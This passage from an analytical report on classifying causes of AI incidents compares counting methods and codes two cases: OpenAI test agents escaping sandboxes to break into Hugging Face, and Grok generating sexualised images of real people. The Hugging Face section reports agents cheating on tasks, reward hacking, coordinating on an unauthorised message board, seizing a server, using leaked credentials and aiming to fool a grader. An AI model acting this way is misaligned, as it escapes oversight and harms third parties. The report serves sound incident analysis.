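If misuse and deployment context were unrelated, about 36 incidents would have both (52% of 70). The table has 52 such incidents, which suggests that misuse tends to cause harm where safeguards are weak. A table of pairs can't always show how often three causes occur together, but four kinds of cause have only 15 combinations, so a database can publish the count for each. Readers can then calculate any of the other figures from these counts. If a summary has room for only one figure per cause, the any-mention rate is usually best because it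 doesn't depend on weights or a rule for choosing the primary cause.

### How death statistics handle the same problem

Health statisticians have had to decide for decades how to count deaths that have several causes. A death usually involves several conditions, and a doctor or coroner may list several on the certificate, but official figures mostly count only the "underlying cause", the condition that started the process leading to death. Health officials regard that condition as the point at which to intervene.

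Bishop, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying cause-related mortality in Australia, incorporating multiple causes*, found that Australian deaths in 2017 involved 3.4 causes on average. For 2015 to 2017, they counted deaths by underlying cause, by any mention and by weight. The weighted count gives half of each death to the underlying cause and divides the rest among the contributing conditions. These are some of the results, in deaths per 100,000 people, adjusted for age, with the rank of each condition among all causes:

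| Condition | Underlying cause | Any mention | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 73.3 (1st) | 135.8 (1st) | 63.5 (1st) |
| Hypertension | 2.2 (below 20th) | 76.4 (4th) | 12.5 (10th) |
| Suicide | 12.6 (9th) | Below 20th | 8.1 (19th) |

The number of death certificates that mention hypertension (high blood pressure) is about 35 times the number that give it as the underlying cause. A health minister who saw only the standard figures, which count only underlying causes, might think it hardly killed anyone. Counts that assign each AI incident a single cause may hide the role of competitive pressure and weak safeguards in the same way.

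Bishop and colleagues prefer weighted counts for measuring mortality. They call any-mention rates "highly misleading" for that purpose because those rates count a death once for every cause. That is a fair concern for officials who need the causes to add up to the number of deaths. It matters less for an AI incident database, whose readers mostly want to know how many incidents involved a missing safeguard, so a note that the figures overlap should be enough.

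The weighted method also leaves out complications of the underlying cause, so that one chain of illness isn't given several weights. AI databases shouldn't use this rule. If coders treated competitive pressure as the underlying cause of the refund-agent incident, the missing cap would count as a consequence of that pressure and get no weight, although it was the easiest cause to fix.

Recording practices also affect how many causes appear on death certificates. The average number on coroners' certificates in Australia rose from 2.7 in 2006 to 3.8 in 2017. Bishop and colleagues think this probably reflects both a change in the kinds of deaths coroners saw and administrative changes that made more information available. Weighting raised the Australian rate for mental conditions by 139%, but in a study of French deaths the same weights raised it by only 34%. Part of the gap may come from differences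 in how the two countries fill in certificates. AI incident databases have no common reporting form, so comparisons between them are likely to be less reliable.

### When causes seem to go together

Many AI incidents never reach a database, whereas almost every death in a rich country gets a certificate. Underreporting especially affects co-occurrence tables, because causes that are unrelated across all incidents can look related among the reported ones.

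Suppose 1,000 harmful events occur. Half involve misuse, half involve a missing safeguard, and the two are unrelated, so 250 events have both causes, 250 have only misuse, 250 have only a missing safeguard, and 250 have neither. In one scenario, reporters cover 40% of events with both causes and 10% of the rest, because a crime is more newsworthy when a company's carelessness made it easy. In another, either cause is enough to make an event newsworthy, so reporters cover 40% of events with at least one of the causes and 4% of the rest.

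| | All events | Both causes make a better story | Either cause makes a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and missing safeguard | 250 | 100 | 100 |
| Misuse only | 250 | 25 | 100 |
| Missing safeguard only | 250 | 25 | 100 |
| Neither | 250 | 25 | 10 |
| Missing safeguard, among misuse events | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Missing safeguard, among other events | 50% | 50% | 91% |

Missing safeguards seem to be associated with misuse in the first version and with its absence in the second. Statisticians call this kind of distortion Berkson's bias, after the physician Joseph Berkson, who described it among hospital patients in the 1940s. A researcher who has only the reported incidents can't tell whether either pattern is real.

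Uneven investigation can create a false link between two causes, even if every incident gets into the database. Suppose competitive pressure and skipped testing each contributed to half of 200 incidents, independently of each other. Investigators studied 100 of the incidents closely and found both causes wherever they were present, but the other 100 are known only from short news stories that mention neither cause. The database will show skipped testing in 25 of the 50 incidents with recorded competitive pressure (50%), but in only 25 of the other 150 (17%). This link comes entirely from the difference in how closely the incidents were studied, and it would disappear if coders marked the 100 incidents known only from news stories as "not investigated" and left them out of the comparison.

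Selective reporting is harder to correct, because the missing events aren't in the database. Researchers can check whether a pattern holds in each kind of source, such as news stories, court cases and companies' own reports. If the pattern appears only in news stories, journalists' choices are a likely explanation.

The best data come from settings where somebody examines every run, including the ones in which nothing went wrong. AISI noticed its incident because its security team saw unusual data leaving one test system. It then reviewed all 122 runs and found unsanctioned actions in 10, which left 112 uneventful runs for comparison. AISI suspects that the misconfigured task contributed, and it could check whether the same fault was less common in those 112.

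## Two real incidents coded step by step

The refund agent example was invented, so the coder could have every record they needed. Records of real incidents have gaps, and companies, regulators and courts disagree about what happened. This section applies the same steps to two real incidents from 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. Around the start of the year, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, turned photographs of real women and children into sexualised images when people asked it to.

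### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments with no direct route to the internet, and let them download software from a shared package server inside the company.

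OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. Its investigators were two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

| Date (2026) | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on the package server | OpenAI |
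| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in the server to reach the internet; around this time an internal team notices some of this activity | OpenAI |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to agents using the server as a message board, and let the test continue | OpenAI |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the server, and rebuild it | OpenAI |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | OpenAI |
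| 8 July | Agents get back online and start a new message board | METR |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shares them | METR |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents take part in the intrusion | METR |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | OpenAI |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible | OpenAI |

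The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own computers, and this activity set off the alert of 19 July. OpenAI states that these attacks did not contribute to the intrusion, so they belong in a separate, linked record. The events of May and June belong in this record because OpenAI trained some of the agents while the earlier message board and the route to the internet were available.

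A coder who may enter only one value would choose malfunction, because the agents' own acts were the most immediate cause of the harm and their instructions limited them to one specified flaw. In the MIT fields, the entity is AI. The timing is "before deployment" because about 95% of the agents ran a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. That value is rare in the MIT data. Intent is unclear because the agents deliberately worked towards the break-in, but OpenAI did not want it.

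The label "malfunction" is accurate, but someone who saw only that word would look for a way to fix the model. They wouldn't learn that staff had twice caught agents abusing the same server in the two weeks before the break-in.

The causal tree has room for that:

- Agents gain access to Hugging Face's systems and data, because
  - they look for ways to cheat on the test, because
    - many of them have tasks they can't solve as set, AND
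    - they expect a grader to check how they got their answers, AND
    - training has possibly rewarded them for getting round obstacles
  - AND they pool their discoveries on an unauthorised message board
  - AND they can reach the internet, because of flaws in the package server
  - AND they can get into Hugging Face, because of exposed credentials and flaws in its software
  - AND nobody stops them, because
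    - OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning doesn't cover the test, AND
    - staff don't treat the earlier alerts as a reason to end it.

### Testing the links

The link from the unsolvable tasks is fairly strong. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Agents with larger allowances for reasoning also had more time to go looking, and OpenAI found that agents could be more likely to join the board the more they reasoned. Rerunning the test without the unsolved tasks would check the link directly, but nobody has published such a rerun.

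The share of tasks that are impossible is less certain. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators put it at 30–40%, compared with OpenAI's 22%. Both figures could be right if some agents got the flag by a route the creators hadn't intended and OpenAI counted those answers as correct.

The agents' false belief about how the test was graded may have contributed as much to the intrusion as the tasks did. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked so that they could fool it, while OpenAI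 describes them as looking for solutions. If METR is right, the intrusion might not have happened had the agents known how the test was scored.

METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical but joined anyway, so the belief doesn't excuse their behaviour as a simple misunderstanding. Some reasoned that the board's research would be useful to everyone, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". A coder can enter both the wrong belief and the wrong priority as cognitive errors.

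Training is harder to assess. OpenAI reports several cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. In one, an agent had to recreate some software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Cheating and unauthorised probing both increased over training runs that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised communication stayed about as frequent, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. These facts about training are well supported, but their role in the intrusion is only "potential" because nobody has shown that the same model would have behaved better without this history.

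Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board to send one another more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent found the credentials and later found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others built on that discovery within hours. The board was almost certainly necessary for an attack on this scale, though a single persistent agent might have managed a smaller break-in.

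The software flaws show the limits of a narrow counterfactual test. On 5 and 6 July, staff blocked the routes that agents had used through the package server. By 8 July, agents had found another way out. This intrusion depended on that particular flaw, but agents who had just replaced one route might well have replaced the next. It is more useful to record that the test environment left the agents connected to a shared server that could reach the internet. OpenAI later removed the server from these environments.

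The missed warnings are the best-documented organisational factor. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the server as a message board, but OpenAI says the board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. A CAST investigation looks for this kind of missing feedback, in which information doesn't reach the people who could act on it. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but doesn't explain why on-call staff thought it safe to let the test continue.

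### OpenAI's retrospective tests

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without several safeguards that its public products use, including standing instructions to stay within bounds, a second model that reviews risky actions, and filters that block dangerous hacking requests. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym, with and without the production instructions and the software that surrounds the model in production. It found that the rate "can drop over 100x" with both in place.

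This very large effect supports coding the missing safeguards as a cause. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and didn't publish the number of runs or a range for the estimate. Its use of "can" suggests that the estimate is a best case. The comparison changed the instructions and the software together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI had also shut down the research model that led the intrusion on 25 July, so the result may come from a different model.

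A hundredfold drop might not have prevented the harm either. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, 7 agents would have taken part instead of 700, and one agent was enough to find the credentials. But 7 agents might never have started a message board. We can't tell from the rate for a single agent what a large group would have done.

Coders also have to decide which missing safeguard to imagine in place. The production filters would have flagged the dangerous parts of the test, and METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But a test of hacking ability can't measure much if filters stop the hacking, so OpenAI had a good reason to switch them off. It is less obvious why OpenAI left out a reviewer of risky actions. When OpenAI ran its reviewing model on a set of the original transcripts, the model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

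OpenAI also states that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents described what they were doing very openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI expanded the system after learning what this incident looked like, which makes this retrospective test easier to pass.

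Paging staff also helps only if they act on the alert. Alerts had reached staff on 27 June and 5 July, and the tests were running again by 7 July. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The monitoring might well have prevented the intrusion if that rule had also been in place, but without the rule it might have produced another alert like the one in June.

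### The record for Hugging Face

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which limited them to examining the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope left out how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, how far the security compromise extended, and OpenAI's own investigation and remedies. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

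Within that scope, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had taken part in the intrusion. METR warns that the agents were often unreliable and may have described the attackers too charitably.

The evidence for what the agents did therefore comes from two investigations, but almost all the evidence about OpenAI's own actions comes from OpenAI. Its admissions about missed alerts are fairly credible because they reflect badly on it. The absence of other organisational causes from its account is weak evidence that there were none.

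| Level | Factor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Agents put passing the test above limits they recognised | Present, known |
| Cognitive | Agents wrongly expect a check on how they got their answers | Present, known |
| System | Training rewarded cheating and unauthorised probing | Present, potential |
| Contextual | Unsolvable tasks and large reasoning allowances | Present, known |
| Contextual | Flaws in the package server and at Hugging Face; exposed credentials | Present, known |
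| Contextual | Production instructions and review of risky actions left out | Present, known |
| Organisational | Monitoring of agents' reasoning did not cover the test | Present, potential |
| Organisational | Staff let tests continue or resume after alerts | Present, known |
| Outside pressure | Rivalry with other developers | Not investigated |

This list separates the factors OpenAI has admitted from those a coder has to infer, but it omits the order of events. It doesn't show that the server was rebuilt between the second alert and the intrusion.

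The multi-label record is shorter:

| Kind of cause | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Absent | Investigators examined the instructions and found none to attack Hugging Face |
| Malfunction | Present, known | The agents broke limits that they recognised |
| Deployment context | Present, known | Missing safeguards, a shared server and missed alerts |
| Competitive pressure | Not investigated | Neither investigation examined it |

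Misuse is coded "absent" because OpenAI told the models to hack, as KQED points out, but did not tell them to leave the test or break into another company. Headlines about an "attack" could still lead a coder to file the incident under malicious actors. Outsiders have to trust METR's description of the instructions, because OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

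Whether OpenAI should have foreseen the intrusion is a separate question about fault. OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Both accounts are compatible with the record above.

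Another of California's allegations matters more to people who use incident data. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. If that is correct, a database built from OpenAI's public disclosures would contain at most about a third of these incidents.

### The Grok images

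xAI's Grok runs inside X, the social network, where users can address it in public posts. The evidence for this incident comes from regulators, news reports and lawsuits, with nothing like the two technical investigations of the Hugging Face intrusion.

- In late December 2025, a feature for altering images and videos went live. Users soon realised that Grok would undress people in photographs, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*.
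- Between 25 December and 1 January, the group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images it studied showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women.
- In early January, X's Safety account warned of consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the statement.
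- On 12 January, the UK's online safety regulator opened a formal investigation. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) reported that X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.
- In July, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*.
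- On 1 August, a Minnesota ban on apps and websites that let users make such images without consent took effect. xAI tried to block the law and failed, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).
- In late November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. An EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect in early December.

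*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes users altering photographs of real people, including children, with requests that needed no skill, only a picture and a few words. Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Harrison Dupré describes millions of sexualised images in all, mostly of women and girls.

Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) summarises a lawsuit by the founder of MuslimGirl.com. She alleges that several accounts replied to a photograph she posted, asking Grok for sexually explicit images of her, and that Grok posted them, including some that showed her without her hijab. She also alleges that after she reported the images, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. No court has ruled on these claims.

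An editor could record this episode as one incident or as many thousands. A single record makes sense because the images came from the same feature in the same period and have the same set of causes. Any case with enough evidence of its own can have a linked record. Harrison Dupré also mentions a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee, whose abusers made images from school photographs and spread them online. A coder should add that case only after checking that the images came from the same feature.

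If the incident could have only one label, it would almost certainly be misuse. Users asked for the images, and Computer Weekly describes the episode as "what is being regarded as misuse". xAI also holds users responsible in its lawsuit, as X did in its January warning. Misuse did contribute, since Grok would not have altered these photographs if nobody had asked it to. But a rule that strictly selects the cause nearest the harm would not select misuse, because in Al-Khatahtbeh's account the last act before the harm was Grok publishing the image under her photograph.

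In outline, the tree looks like this:

- Sexualised images of real people spread on X, because
  - users ask Grok to make them
  - AND Grok complies, because
    - it has too few restrictions on altering images of real people, OR
    - it has restrictions and they fail
  - AND Grok can publish the results on a public network
  - AND X is slow to stop them.

The OR means the evidence doesn't show which alternative is true, or whether both are. Deployment context contributed in either case. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* observes that embedding the model in X let a much wider audience use it to make deepfakes. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how a stranger could take a photograph from someone's post, sexualise it and circulate it without leaving the platform.

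Determined abusers could have used another tool, as the students in Almendralejo did in 2023. The missing restriction was therefore necessary for these images but not for all images of this kind. It probably had its largest effect on scale, because it let people make such images who would never have looked for a specialised app. The measures X announced by 15 January could test this, although the announcement alone is not evidence that they worked. If the number of such images fell sharply afterwards and other tools did not make up the difference, the missing restriction explains most of the episode.

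### Whether Grok malfunctioned

The malfunction label depends on what xAI and X intended. If they meant Grok to refuse these requests and it failed to, it malfunctioned. If they chose to let it comply, it worked as designed, like the image generator that had no rule against fake receipts. In that case, only the misuse and deployment context labels apply.

The two states take the second view. According to Harrison Dupré, they allege that the companies intentionally gave Grok weaker safeguards to lure users. Oregon's attorney general said the lack of safety measures was "considered a feature, not a bug". X warned users against making illegal content and xAI sued one for doing so, but this is weak evidence against the states' claim about Grok's design, because a company can forbid a use in its rules without building anything to prevent it.

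"Unresolved" is the right value until somebody publishes the design documents, the instructions xAI gave the model or the results of its tests. If the states prove that the weak safeguards were deliberate, malfunction will no longer be a possible cause, even though the companies' conduct will look worse. A longer list of causes is therefore not a sign of greater fault.

| Factor | Status | Basis |
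|---|---|---|
| Users ask for sexualised images of real people | Present, known | Regulators, news reports and lawsuits |
| Grok complies with simple requests | Present, known | The same |
| Grok is embedded in a public network and can post there | Present, known | CMS; Popular AI |
| Restrictions are too weak by design | Unresolved | Virginia and Oregon allege it |
| No updated risk assessment before the launch | Unresolved | Ofcom is examining it |
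| X responds slowly to reports | Present, potential | News reports; Al-Khatahtbeh alleges it in her own case |
| Rivalry with other companies | Not investigated | The allegations concern users and profit |

The row on risk assessment comes from SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), which lists the questions Ofcom set out to answer, including whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. If X did not, it resembles the retailer that skipped its tests, but a coder would still have to show that an assessment would have led X to restrict the feature. Ofcom was still publishing updates on the investigation in October.

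The resulting multi-label record is nearly the reverse of the one for Hugging Face:

| Kind of cause | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Present, known | Users requested the images |
| Malfunction | Unresolved | It depends on what the companies intended |
| Deployment context | Present, known | A feature that complied with simple requests, inside a public network |
| Competitive pressure | Not investigated | The states allege a commercial motive but nobody has examined rivalry |

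### Competitive pressure in the two incidents

Neither incident has the evidence needed to record competitive pressure as established, although anyone who follows the AI industry could easily assume that it contributed to both.

In the Hugging Face incident, California alleges that OpenAI has a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also alleges that OpenAI pressed ahead with tests despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. California makes these allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but doesn't claim direct knowledge. In the complaint's introduction, it blames growth and speed but doesn't name a rival that made OpenAI hurry.

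An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs may well have had similar trouble with their agents, but that doesn't show that competition with them affected OpenAI's tests.

The obvious decision to examine is OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July, a day after the rebuilt server came online. Its own responders had told it that agents had taken control of the old server. If a message gave a competitor's imminent model release as the reason the tests had to restart, it would be good evidence of competitive pressure. A message about an ordinary research deadline would support California's claim about speed, but not a claim about rivalry.

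The Grok allegations come closer. Virginia and Oregon allege that xAI weakened its safeguards to attract users, and Virginia adds that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits". These allegations support only a profit motive. They don't include evidence that another company's product, or the fear of losing users to it, led xAI to loosen the safeguards.

Harrison Dupré reports that Musk praised a rise in X's user numbers while the images were spreading. This is some evidence that he valued growth, but it can't show why the companies launched the feature as they did, because he made the comment after the launch.

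In both incidents, a commercial motive has been alleged, but competitive pressure is only assumed. Coders should enter "not investigated" for competitive pressure and record the allegation in a note, naming whoever made it. These entries could change if the lawsuits make internal messages public.

### The formats compared

| Format | Hugging Face | Grok | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single label | Malfunction | Misuse | How the companies ran the systems |
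| Causal tree | Connects the unsolvable tasks, the flaws and the missed alerts | Leaves open whether restrictions failed or never existed | Coders can't easily tally it across incidents |
| Factor list | Separates what OpenAI admits from what coders infer | Separates documented facts from allegations | The order of events and how the factors combined |
| Multi-label record | Malfunction and deployment context | Misuse and deployment context, with malfunction unresolved | Which part of the deployment went wrong |

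Under a single-label scheme, one incident would count as a malfunction and the other as misuse, with no cause in common. With multiple labels, deployment context is also recorded as contributing to both. This is useful to anyone deciding where to direct effort, because in each case the company either already used safeguards elsewhere or announced new ones within weeks.

The shared label also omits important differences between the incidents. At OpenAI, staff received warnings about their own agents and kept testing, while at X, a public feature carried out harmful requests from strangers. A regulator who saw only "deployment context: present" in both records would need the factor lists to tell whether to require faster responses to alarms or tighter limits on what a product will do.

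## Reporting a compound harm and assigning responsibility

A public database can hold a whole causal tree, but a company reporting an incident to a regulator may have to fit it to a legal definition or pick one type from a list. The person filling in the form has to decide whether the incident meets the definition, then give the required answer without discarding the other causes.

### What the law counts as an incident

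The European Commission's draft guidance on reporting (2025) quotes the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident". An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" allows the definition to cover compound harms, because a person or another system can act between the AI system and the harm.

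The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires developers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, to report serious incidents to national authorities. They must report as soon as they have established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists shorter limits of ten days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure. A company therefore can't wait until it has finished a causal tree, and a link that a coder would tag "potential", meaning that it probably exists, should be enough to require a report. The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act that July, so companies should check the current date for their type of system.

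Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk have a separate duty to tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents, as the law firm Freshfields points out. Those that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 agree to report the chain of events that led directly or indirectly to the incident, along with a root-cause analysis. The analysis should cover the model's outputs and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. For the refund agent, the analysis would include the jailbreak and the broken refund rule. The missing cap and the rival's launch would belong only in the chain of events, because neither directly explains the model's output.

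The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk". According to Tech Policy Press, such a risk must involve a single incident that causes death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

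Here is how the refund-agent incident fares under both definitions:

| Law | What qualifies | Refund-agent incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Death or serious harm to health | No |
| EU | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
| EU | Breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | No sign of one |
| EU | Serious harm to property or the environment | Very unlikely, at $4,000 |
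| California | Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury | No, the customer only sent a prompt |
| California | Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, the loss is 250,000 times too small |
| California | Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| California | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and so shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | No, the customer deceived the agent |

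The incident would probably fall outside both laws anyway, since a shop's refund agent is unlikely to be a high-risk system and the retailer doesn't develop frontier models.

None of these answers depends on how many causes the incident had. They would be the same if the retailer had no rival and had tested the agent thoroughly. Suppose instead that a hospital hurried out a high-risk dosing system to keep up with a competitor and set no maximum dose. If a patient died after someone used a crafted prompt to get past the system's rules, the kinds of cause would be the same as in the retailer's case, but this would be a serious incident under EU law. The size and type of the harm usually matter more to the duty to report than the mixture of causes does.

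Causes matter somewhat more in California, where three of the four definitions describe how the harm comes about. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped OpenAI's control, but the loss-of-control definition wouldn't cover them because they injured nobody. For a harm to count as catastrophic, a frontier model must also "materially contribute" to it. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model's own contribution wasn't material. In a compound case, a developer could argue that the other software caused most of the harm, and a counterfactual test or a replay would be good evidence for or against that argument.

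The definitions also differ on near misses. If the retailer's bank had blocked the $4,000 payment, the EU definition would not have applied, however many safeguards had failed, because there would have been no harm. California's definition of deception by a model doesn't require harm to have occurred. According to *Open Problems*, New York's RAISE Act has adopted California's definition, replacing an earlier draft that set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

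Mandatory reports will therefore contain little about small compound harms, even though a $4,000 loss can reveal the same missing safeguard as a much larger one. Outsiders may not learn much about large compound harms either. Under the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, officials who send an incident report to lawmakers or other agencies must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

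### Giving one answer and keeping the rest

When a form allows only one type, the coder should follow the form's rule for choosing it. If the form has no rule, the closest cause is the best default, for the reasons given earlier, as long as the coder states that they used this rule. The coder should avoid "other", which would make a well-understood compound harm look unexplained.

The retailer's entry might look like this:

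| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of incident | Malfunction |
| Selection rule | Cause closest to the harm; the form has no rule of its own |
| Other causes | Misuse, deployment context and competitive pressure, all known |
| Attached | Factor list, with the evidence for each factor |
| Unresolved | Whether adversarial testing would have found the jailbreak |
| Not investigated | How the model became vulnerable to the jailbreak; whether its developer already knew |

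If the form has a comments box, the retailer can warn readers in one sentence: "We chose malfunction as the closest cause, but fraud by a customer, a missing refund cap and a launch brought forward to match a rival also contributed." If not, the retailer can keep the full record under the same reference number and send it if the regulator asks.

One company's report will rarely cover every cause. The retailer knows why it had no cap, but only the model's developer can say how the model was trained. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the official database and added information to another 7% that other people had also reported. A regulator could get the same benefit for AI by giving all reports of one event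 a shared number. Without one, the retailer's report of a missing cap and the developer's report of a jailbreak might look like two incidents with one cause each.

### Matching factors to the people who can act

A factor list is more useful if each factor has somebody beside it who could change it.

| Factor | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness to the jailbreak | The model's developer | Train the model to resist it and warn customers |
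| Missing cap and skipped tests | The retailer, as deployer | Set a cap; have a manager approve every dropped check |
| The jailbreak itself | The customer, as user | Not commit fraud |
| Pressure to match the rival | A regulator or trade body | Require the same checks of every retailer |

The customer could have prevented the loss most easily, but the retailer can't rely on every customer being honest. A report that includes an entry for a user should therefore also include one for whoever can limit what a single dishonest user can do.

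The last row is the hardest to act on. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a government agency that would analyse the root causes of incidents and could then require all relevant AI providers to improve their security and safety procedures. Applying the same rule to every provider helps with competitive pressure, because no company falls behind by being the first to slow down. But the proposal covers only the most extreme threats to national security, and few governments would set up an agency to deal with improper refunds. For small harms, a trade body or an insurer could more plausibly set the common rule.

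### How companies responded to past incidents

Identifying who could act on a harm doesn't ensure that they will. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied what happened after AI incidents became public. In March 2025, they downloaded all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, with their 4,743 reports, and recorded who had been harmed and whether the developer and deployer were known. They then looked closely at the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had tagged at least one report as a "response", and compared groups of similar incidents that did and didn't get responses.

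| Developer and deployer | Share of all incidents | Share of the 48 with a tagged response |
|---|---|---|
| Known, and the same organisation | 45% | 33% |
| Both unknown | 9.4% | 29% |

Richards and colleagues conclude, surprisingly, that a response is no more likely when the responsible party can be identified. The editors had meant to tag official statements by developers and deployers, but only 5 of the 163 tagged reports fitted that description. Many of the others recorded what victims, parents and lawmakers did. About 80% of the incidents in the second row involved deepfakes. In one, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, and the 21 tagged responses cover parents' letters, a police investigation and calls for new laws. So the table mostly shows that people can demand action without knowing whom to blame, and it is much weaker evidence about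 whether companies answer for harms they helped to cause.

There are also only about 16 incidents in the first row and 14 in the second. The editors began tagging in 2023, and if deepfakes made up more of the incidents they handled from then on, that could explain part of the difference. Richards and colleagues warn that the database reflects what English-language media cover and what a few prolific volunteers submit.

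Richards and colleagues found that the companies' five official responses, which include Microsoft's blog post about its racist chatbot Tay, expressed an intention to learn but didn't explain what the company had learned or would change. When large language models from big technology companies caused harm in other businesses' products, the researchers found no response from the model's maker. The refund agent would be such a case if the retailer had built it on another company's model. A victim's standing may also affect how a company responds. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay insulted its users but opened a formal inquiry within a month of harming an organisation. This compares only two cases, and the researchers call the evidence tentative.

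The study didn't code causes, so it can't show whether incidents with several causes get weaker responses than incidents with one.

### Whether a long list of causes dilutes blame

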